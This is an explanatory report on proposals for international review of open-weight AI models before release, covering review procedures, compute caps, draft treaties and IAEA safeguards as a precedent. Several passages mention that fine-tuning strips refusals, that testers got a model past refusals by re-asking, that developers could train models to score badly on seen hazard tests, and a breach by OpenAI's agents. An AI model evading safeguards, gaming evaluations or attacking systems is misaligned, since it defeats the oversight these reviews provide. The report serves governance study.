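# International review of open-weight AI models before release

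## What review before an open release would involve

A trained AI model, such as one that runs a chatbot or a coding assistant, is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and a model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. Under some proposals for an AI treaty, developers in member states would submit a model to an international review body before publishing its weights. The body would test what the model can do in areas such as cyberattack and biology. No such body exists, but the proposals imply a fairly definite procedure. The reason for wanting one lies in how an open release differs from selling access.

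"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, points out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for a reviewer, because somebody who wants to repurpose a model needs the weights, which the developer publishes.

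### What a developer gives up on release

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, so it can log requests, filter answers, ban customers or switch the model off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched off two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have disabled the copies that others had downloaded.

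In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) identified the difficulties: people can modify open weights arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Modification matters most for testing because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training (fine-tuning) on someone else's machine can remove the refusals. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, wrote in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the then-current methods for making a model resist such tampering. Sometimes users can get past refusals without modifying the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks in 2026, the testers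 asked again a few times.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier defence. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found that this could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. But developers have to filter the data before training, so a reviewer who first sees the finished model and asks for filtering may be asking them to train the model again.

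Licence terms do not make up for the control a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. A developer who regrets a release can slow the spread by withdrawing the download, but cannot recall copies that others already have.

### The case for openness and the case for review

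Open release has real benefits, as some of the people who test these models acknowledge. Some safety research needs the weights themselves. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to a supplier, and no supplier can alter or retire that model. Open models are also cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reported that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), Canada's 2026 national AI strategy treats open-source AI as an alternative to dependence on a few proprietary systems. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, noted that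 most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and argued that an American ban would give up the market without making anyone safer. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported that, by Microsoft's count, more than 270 organisations backed a July 2026 letter against premature limits.

The case for review starts from the fact that published weights cannot be recalled, so a test result can change the outcome only before publication. At present each developer decides alone what to do before publishing. Özcan and colleagues compared two models from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 with minimal constraints, and an updated version of R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison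 is loose because, as Özcan and colleagues concede, general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, but it shows that one firm's caution does not bind others. Defenders of openness reply that open models also help defence. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* answered that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

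Many of the arguments for openness are arguments against bans. A review that approved most models quickly would preserve most of the benefits of openness. Long delays and mistaken refusals would not, so the details of the procedure matter a good deal.

### The steps of a review

Review would begin with the developer declaring to the review body that a candidate model exists, how much computation went into training it, what the company's own tests found and when it hopes to publish. The treaty would have to define which models must be declared, and the review body would have to decide how far to trust the declarations. European campaigners have already raised the problem of trust in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They objected that the most demanding duties in EU law rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the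 capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

The lightest form of access lets testers send questions to the model on the developer's servers and read the answers. That may give a fair picture of what customers of a closed model will get, but not of what users of an open-weight model will get, because they will hold the weights and can change them. The UK AI Security Institute therefore rates full-access audits and filtering of training data as the two most important tools for open-weight risk. Full access can mean giving inspectors a copy of the model or letting them work on the developer's premises. A copy is more convenient, but it creates a second place from which the weights can leak. A leak matters even when the developer intends to publish the weights, because the model may fail the review and the weights would then need to stay private.

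The testers then run the capability evaluation. In the British institute's cyber work, for example, testers set each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and then longer exercises on simulated networks. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model generally got ten attempts at it. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for an open release because a patient downloader might fix the second problem with better tools. Bringing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. The institute made no special effort at it for the open-weight models and says its results probably understate their abilities slightly. A review body would have to try harder, including by fine-tuning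 the model as an attacker would.

Whoever decides on a release would compare the test results with some threshold. A false pass occurs when the tests miss a dangerous ability and the model is released, and a false hold occurs when they delay or block a model that was safe to release. Approval could also be partial. Özcan and colleagues proposed tiers, in which credentialed researchers could download a model judged too risky for everyone else. A treaty would also have to settle who decides: the body's technical staff, a council of member states, or the developer's own government on the body's advice.

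A decision that can hurt anyone has to be open to appeal, but appeals are difficult because a developer contesting a finding will ask to see the test. For biology or cyberattacks, the test may be hazardous, and a developer who has seen it can train the next model to do badly on it. A panel with access to the secret material would probably have to rehear the case. While it does, the developer's unreleased model becomes less competitive every month.

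Finally, somebody has to check that the published file is the one that was reviewed. A standard program can turn any file into a short string, called a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one weight does. The review body publishes the hash of the file it tested, and anybody can compare it with the hash of the download. But developers often publish several versions, such as compressed copies for smaller machines, and each has its own hash. And if the testers only reached the model through the developer's servers, they need proof that the servers were running that file. Updates raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a treaty must define how much further training makes a reviewed model a new candidate for review. A matching hash also doesn't show how users will modify the file afterwards, so the fine-tuning in the evaluation has to cover that.

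### Notification, testing and clearance

Review before release can give an authority very different amounts of power over the developer. Under notification, the developer tells the authority about the model and may publish without waiting for consent. Under testing without a veto, the authority examines the model and reports its findings, but the developer still decides whether to publish. Under clearance, the developer may not publish until the authority agrees. Proposals for "evaluation before release" often don't specify which of these would apply.

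Governments have done the middle one, mostly after release. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had published it and judged that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time of its release. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that it would test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, once the weights were public. Such tests can warn defenders, but they come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

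Requiring clearance before release is the most contested form of review. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered the whole range of options. In its *Recommendations*, the agency favoured monitoring, wanted criteria for which models should be tested before release, and left licensing open as a later option. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at the time or to rule out restrictions permanently. Licensing also raises a free-speech question under American law. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argued that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing regime should carry free-speech protections regardless.

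No international body has any of these powers over an open release. The closest current proposal comes from Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, who in September 2026 described a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, as reported in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations, so a close copy could not veto a release. The same day, 20 countries called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", while President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any such scheme, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. By early December, Solomon was calling the board urgent but did not say directly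 whether it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

Existing government oversight of open-weight models is partial. The European Union imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models and can order a model off the market, though such an order would not affect copies already downloaded. The American voluntary review of frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models.

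### Why a compute cap would not be enough

Some treaty designs limit the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). With such a cap in force, testing might seem redundant. The trouble is that compute predicts ability only roughly, and the ability a developer can get from a given amount keeps rising. The research group Epoch AI publishes training-compute estimates beside scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number:

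| Model (developer) | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (DeepSeek) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, was trained with a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have forbidden GPT-4 and allowed Kimi K2.5. If the estimate for Grok 4 is roughly right, xAI used more than 80 times as much compute as Moonshot to reach about the same score half a year earlier. The two DeepSeek models suggest that the compute needed for a given score also fell within one company. The uncertainty ranges are about nine points wide, so the difference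 between those two models could be partly noise, but the gap between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 is far too large for that.

A compute cap could also miss specialised models. NTIA officials observed that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than a general chatbot. They recommended using compute as a first filter to identify models for closer examination. A treaty could do the same by capping the largest training runs and requiring capability tests for models trained below the cap. The alternative is to lower the cap repeatedly, which would mean renegotiating the limit that is hardest to agree on every year or so.

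### How far open models trail

Closed models usually reach a given ability before open-weight models do. American officials called this delay the "policymaking runway", and several groups now measure it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the delay averaged four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months, so by that measure the gap has widened slightly.

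On hacking alone, the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from short tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, which the institute gives less weight because it has fewer of them. The institute declined to extrapolate because two closed models released in April 2026 had made unusually large jumps, and it was unclear how soon open models would match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's cyber index as of October 2026. The two organizations use different tests, so their figures together don't show a trend.

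All of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objected that Epoch and CAISI run models in simple standard set-ups instead of the coding tools for which developers train them. *How far behind are open models*, from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It added that poor hosting by third parties may make open models look worse than they are on private tests, which would overstate the gap.

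Even a lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models helps a review body prepare. Testers have usually been able to study a closed model of similar ability before an open-weight candidate arrives, so they can have the relevant tests ready. This works only while open models stay behind, and only for abilities that someone thought to look for in the closed models.

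## Draft treaties and what they say about releasing models

Two of the most detailed texts for an AI treaty come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The two share most of their wording but give power to different people. Both regulate training, and neither has a clause on publishing a model's weights, so a developer who trained a model within the limits could publish it without breaking either agreement.

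### The annotated treaty

Under the annotated treaty, member states would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. Its 15-member Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected with geography taken into account. Each would have one vote and no veto. A technical secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work.

The limits depend on compute. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would post-training (any further training after the main run, including fine-tuning) with more than 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run to the agency before it starts. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and agency staff get supervised access to the data. The agency can later ask for the finished model and for checkpoints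 (copies saved during training). If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without telling the agency.

The agency has 30 days to answer a report, and if it doesn't reply, the training run is approved. However, the agency can extend this period without limit by giving notice that it needs longer. A government may appeal an excessive delay to the Director-General or the Council, but a company may not, so a developer would depend on its government to take up the case. The rule therefore protects developers if the agency loses their file, but does very little for them if the agency is overworked or hostile.

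The 30-day period runs before training, when there is no model to test. A release review would have to start later, once the developer has a finished candidate. A release clause could borrow the silence rule, but a missed deadline would then do more harm. An agency that overlooks a training report can still pause the run two months in, but if it overlooks a release, other people will already have copies of the model.

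### The November 2025 paper

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, keep the same compute limits and change the institutions. Their Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical staff, called the Coalition Technical Body.

Unlike the annotated treaty, the paper's agreement does not treat silence as approval. A training run above 10²² FLOP may start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the training site, have approved it in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and they also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A run therefore cannot start if either inspector is absent or does not respond. If a release review copied these procedures, a staff shortage would tend to let models pass wrongly under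 the annotated treaty and hold them back wrongly under the paper's agreement.

In both texts, Article XIII lets the international staff require tests of any model that came out of a declared run. The staff carry out the tests at their own facilities or at monitored data centres. The stated purpose is to find out whether the compute limits need to change. Officials of member states may learn which tests the staff ran and receive a summary of the results, but they get no access to a model trained elsewhere unless its owner agrees.

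According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, test details are "secret by default", but the Director-General can share more if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A finding that a model would greatly help ransomware gangs would presumably not meet that standard, although hospitals and banks would want to know about it before the weights are released.

The United States and China can get around the secrecy because Article X of the paper's agreement requires the technical body to pass them everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. But Article XIII keeps governments from accessing models they did not train, so it is unclear whether a checkpoint counts as "information" under Article X. If it does, a Chinese or American company that submits a finished model for testing is also giving it to the other country's government. A company that plans to publish its weights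 has less to fear from this than one that sells access, unless the tests go badly and the weights have to stay private.

### Provisions that come close

Both texts forbid governments to share prohibited research, including by publishing it. But the prohibition covers methods, such as more efficient training techniques or better chip designs. A trained model is a product of such methods, and neither text treats its weights as research.

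The rules on outsiders have a similar gap. AI chip sales to a state outside the treaty face a presumption of denial, but its citizens could still download any open-weight model from a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop outsiders from using AI models over the internet. That would accomplish little if comparable weights were public.

The power to pause applies to training runs, so it ends when training ends. In the paper's version, an inspector does have some leverage over release, because the text does not restrict the grounds for refusal. An inspector who knows that a developer plans to publish a model could refuse the training run for that reason, but would have to decide before anyone could test the model.

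The lack of a release clause follows from how MIRI's staff think about the danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They cap compute instead, below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. If everything under the cap is harmless, it doesn't matter who holds the weights. They also argue that governments must act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to police how models are run as well as how they are trained, which is more intrusive. The worst case would be a dangerous model whose weights had been published, since people would run it on their own machines.

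Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is a guess, because nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities. If tests under Article XIII show that the cap is too high, the Director-General can lower the limits immediately for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that requires the Council's approval. In the annotated treaty, a majority of the members present is enough, so six votes could approve the change if only the minimum of ten members attended. In the paper's version, either the United States or China could block it. Lower limits would restrict the next model and any large modification of the current one, but they would not retract the current one if its developer had already published it.

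A release clause would also be much easier to add later to the paper's agreement, which the United States and China could amend between themselves, than to the annotated treaty. The treaty requires every member to accept an amendment, though a proposal that the Council recommends passes if no member objects within 90 days.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and publishes the weights. Under the annotated treaty, the training is legal because it uses half the compute allowed by the cap. It also uses fifty times the reporting threshold, so the company's government must first send the agency the code and the compute estimate. If the agency doesn't answer within thirty days, training can start. The agency may ask for the finished model and test it, but unless it paused the run before training ended, the company breaks no rule by publishing the weights, whatever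 the tests showed.

Now somebody downloads the model and wants to train it further. More than 10²³ FLOP is illegal, and between 10²² and 10²³ the downloader's government has to file a report. Below 10²² there is no oversight at all. The largest group of AI chips that may stay outside monitored facilities is equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs about 990 × 10¹² operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a realistic training run uses perhaps half of that:

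16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. With or without that assumption, the treaty lets a person with half a million dollars of hardware train for a week or two in private.

The allowance of 10²² FLOP is only 2% of the compute the company used, but it still permits substantial further training. For a given model, training compute grows in proportion to the amount of text, so if the company trained on three trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the downloader can train it on 60 billion more, about as much text as several hundred thousand books. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, as the previous section described.

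The allowance also applies to each run separately, and neither text has a rule for adding up successive runs, so a downloader could stop a run just short of the limit and start another from the resulting model. Better prompts and tools don't count as training, though Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some critical test.

A release review inside such a treaty would therefore need to test what the model can do after a competent person has used 10²² FLOP to train it further and connected it to good tools, because the treaty allows anyone to do this unobserved. Reviewers could easily match the compute, since on the paper's figures 1,000 H100s get through 10²² FLOP in under three hours. Choosing the training data would be harder. Reviewers will make a few attempts with data chosen by a few specialists, while thousands of people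 may make their own attempts after publication. To allow for the attempts they didn't think of, sensible reviewers would withhold approval from any model within some margin of the danger threshold, though it isn't obvious how large that margin should be.

Treaty drafters could instead lower the reporting threshold to reduce how much modification is legal without a report. The same 16 chips would reach a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in a day and a half. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and a lower one would cover a lot of university research. A lower threshold would also work only if people obeyed it. Someone who ignored the law could reach 10²³ FLOP on 16 unmonitored chips in about five months.

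### Models that are already public

Many models would already be over the cap when a treaty on these terms began. Scher and colleagues estimate that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several times the cap. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Every open-weight model in the Epoch AI figures in the previous section is also above the cap. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that have already been released. They think governments can stop people from heavily modifying those models, so they limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which is 2.5% of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-R1.

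Anyone can already download general models trained with eight or ten times as much compute as the candidate's 5 × 10²³ FLOP. With similar training methods, the candidate would usually be the weaker model. Blocking it would hurt its developer without protecting anyone, so the reviewer should ask what the candidate adds to what is already public.

Better training methods would change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, 5 × 10²³ FLOP would achieve what took 4.5 × 10²⁴ at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. The drafts would ban the research behind this trend. If the ban held, a review of general models under the cap would find few problems. But Scher and colleagues admit that a small project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware,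 which would make it hard to detect. Release review would then guard against a failure of the research ban, which seems a good reason to include it.

Specialised models are a separate problem. The paper's agreement encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, and both texts allow exemptions from the cap for medical technology. If one of the small biological design tools that the NTIA described took less than 10²² FLOP to train, the agency would never learn of it. A release clause would therefore also have to refer to a model's purpose or training data.

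### National gates under an international agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes what it calls release gate regulation. Independent testers, such as government AI safety institutes, would examine a model before deployment, with structured access to it and perhaps access to its weights. A national regulator would then decide whether to authorise deployment. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could require more tests, more precautions in how the company deploys the model, or further training on different data.

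Belfield would put an International AI Agency above the national regulators. It would write common standards, monitor whether states and firms followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. National regulators would keep the authority to approve models. States without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips, which would give them a strong reason to take part.

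Belfield's scheme has a real gate, but it suits open-weight models poorly in some respects. The compute threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ FLOP, which he expects to rise, and Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that. In his diagram, developers of smaller models do not have to notify anyone before training, but testers still examine the models before release. That would cover Kimi K2.5 if someone told the testers about it in advance. He also assumed five to ten very large companies, each making a big jump every year or two, and open-weight developers have not followed that pattern.

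A regulator might approve a hosted model because the company filters its answers, but when deciding whether to allow an open release, it would have to judge the model without the filter.

Belfield's defence of the nuclear analogy has the same limitation. Critics objected that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. He replied that this may be true of the trained model but is certainly not true of training, which needs enormous data centres. That is a convincing argument for inspecting training, but a release gate deals with the trained model, where he accepts that the objection may hold.

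### Certifying states instead of models

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international body certify states rather than test individual models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises the proposal as an International AI Organisation that would set standards and certify whether each state complies with them. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Belfield likens the design to the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money-laundering controls, though he regards the difference between certifying states and monitoring projects as one of degree.

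This would be the least intrusive arrangement for a developer. Its own government would run the tests and decide about the release, no foreign inspector would handle the weights, and the developer would not wait in an international queue. The state would bear the penalty for lax review and could lose its certificate and its trade.

The weak point is that downloading free weights is not trade in the usual sense. A developer in an uncertified state can publish a model, and people in certified states can download it. The penalty would also come late, since a state would lose its certificate some time after the bad release. That may work in aviation, where an unsafe airline has to keep landing at other countries' airports, but a developer needs to publish a model only once.

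### A network of safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals like these and proposed their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would thus both examine models and decide how to act on the findings, whereas Belfield separates the two roles. Scholefield and colleagues describe the network's power as one over development. A developer with a finished model could argue that publishing it is no longer development, so the treaty would have to state that a pause covers release.

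Their review also shows how unsettled the role of testing is. Luca Righetti, whom they cite, argues that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. He wants tests that would convince policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that their systems are safe, though they concede that nobody can yet do this fully.

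Righetti's point that it is reassuring when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities applies to open-weight models only if the testers first modified the model as a downloader would. Requiring proof of safety would in practice mean refusing nearly every capable model, since the UK AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A workable rule would probably require evidence of danger before a release is refused, and require the developer to give testers enough access to look for that evidence properly.

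A network also has to decide whose test results to accept. Marta Ziosi and co-authors, also in the review, expect that an institute may be able to run the deepest tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to recognise its findings. That would require a lot of trust from an American agency relying on Chinese tests of a Chinese model. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues reported that China had no official safety institute and that five organisations shared the equivalent functions. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by placing inspectors from both countries at the site. With open-weight models, other institutes have to rely on the home institute's findings only until the weights are released, after which they can run their own tests.

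### Which models each proposal would reach

Whether a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be regulated depends on the proposal's compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues list the thresholds in several proposals. Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, which would cover the model. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop anything above 10²³, so a private company could not make the model. The thresholds suggested by Trager and co-authors (10²⁴) and the campaign group PauseAI (10²⁵) are too high to cover it.

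| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | What triggers review | Power over publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated treaty | Agency staff | The agency, under a council of 15 | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition Technical Body | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | None, but inspectors can refuse the training run |
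| Belfield | Safety institutes and other independent testers | National regulator | 10²⁶ FLOP for notification; tests before release for smaller models too | Regulator can withhold authorisation to deploy |
| Trager and co-authors | National authorities | National authorities, in a state that the international body certifies | International standards, with 10²⁴ FLOP as a suggested threshold | Depends on national law |
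| Scholefield and colleagues | Network of safety institutes | The same network | A compute threshold | A pause on development, which may not cover a finished model |

A body with power over release could also allow limited access to a model. The tiers that Özcan and colleagues proposed, with weights for credentialed researchers only, could be added to any of these schemes. This would suit a model with worrying but ambiguous test results, because outside researchers could study it while the review continued. It would also increase the risk of leaks.

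### Steps short of a treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They sketch a gradual path that begins with the United States and China and addresses open weights more directly than the agreement does. The steps they say governments could start now include working with China on standards for open model weights and for evaluations, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

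The path would begin with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Scher and colleagues present this as building on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that limits AI control over nuclear weapons. Next, each country would give the other confidential annual reports on its most consequential systems. The reports would cover the systems' purpose, abilities and hardware, but not their weights or algorithms. Each country would also notify the other before major training runs and before deployments above agreed thresholds.

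That last commitment comes closest to a release rule in either MIRI text, and the articles of the full agreement have no equivalent. Scher and colleagues do not define "deployment" there. If the two governments took it to include publishing weights, each would hear about the other's large open releases before they happened. This would only be notification, but it would give network defenders some time to prepare and would require no inspectors or new institution.

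## Nuclear and chemical inspection as a precedent

People who propose an international agency for AI usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide. The IAEA has decades of experience in checking declarations and handling other people's secrets, and a body that tested unreleased models would spend much of its time on both. However, the IAEA has no experience of deciding what anyone may publish.

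### How nuclear safeguards work

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise to use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They declare this material to the IAEA and let the agency check it. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the aim is to detect a diversion of significant quantities in time, and to deter states from trying by making early detection likely.

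Under the rules in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a state must send the agency preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it, and more as the design develops. The information covers the facility's layout, its bookkeeping procedures, and the form, quantity and flow of nuclear material. The agency uses it to decide where to take measurements, so it can have a plan ready by the time the material arrives. The state must also report later changes to the facility that affect inspection.

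Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts, much as a warehouse would, and the agency checks whether they balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, because some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% comes to 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot rule out that 8 kg is enough to make a bomb, so an error of that size could hide enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also count items, take samples for laboratory analysis, seal containers and review camera footage.

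The glossary's term for the amount that might yield one bomb is a "significant quantity". It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon components:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
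| Either one in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Drawing on the glossary, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency therefore aims to detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time. A longer delay may be acceptable in a state where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared material.

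More recently, the agency has begun to estimate how long a particular state would need to complete a route to a weapon's worth of material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) groups these routes by whether they would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Inspectors put the most effort into short routes and the most sensitive materials.

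The IAEA does this work with a fairly small staff. In 2023 it had 1,367 facilities and other locations under safeguards and carried out 3,136 field verifications over 14,302 days, or about four and a half days each. Its safeguards department had 848 staff and a regular budget of €162 million, plus €28 million in extra contributions. An IAEA bulletin puts the core group of inspectors at about 275, while the headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number. Much of the monitoring relies on equipment. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

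For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared, and for 15 it drew no conclusion. The distinction matters because a state can hide a weapons programme, as the agency discovered in Iraq in 1991. In 1995, the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct (US Department of Energy, 2021). In 1997, the board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and to undeclared sites. In mid-2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force.

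### Where the precedent stops

The IAEA checks that declared nuclear material stays where it should. It doesn't judge whether a technology is safe to share or approve physics papers before publication, which would be the nuclear equivalent of reviewing AI models before release. If anything, its statute, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), supports sharing, since one of the agency's functions is to foster the exchange of scientific and technical information on peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Additional Protocol requires states to report some nuclear research, but it exempts theoretical and basic science.

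Safeguards also depend on things that inspectors can count. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the copying. Capability evaluations have no threshold as definite as the 8 kg used for plutonium. Two competent laboratories should agree on the mass of a plutonium sample, but two competent teams can disagree about how much a model would help a hacker.

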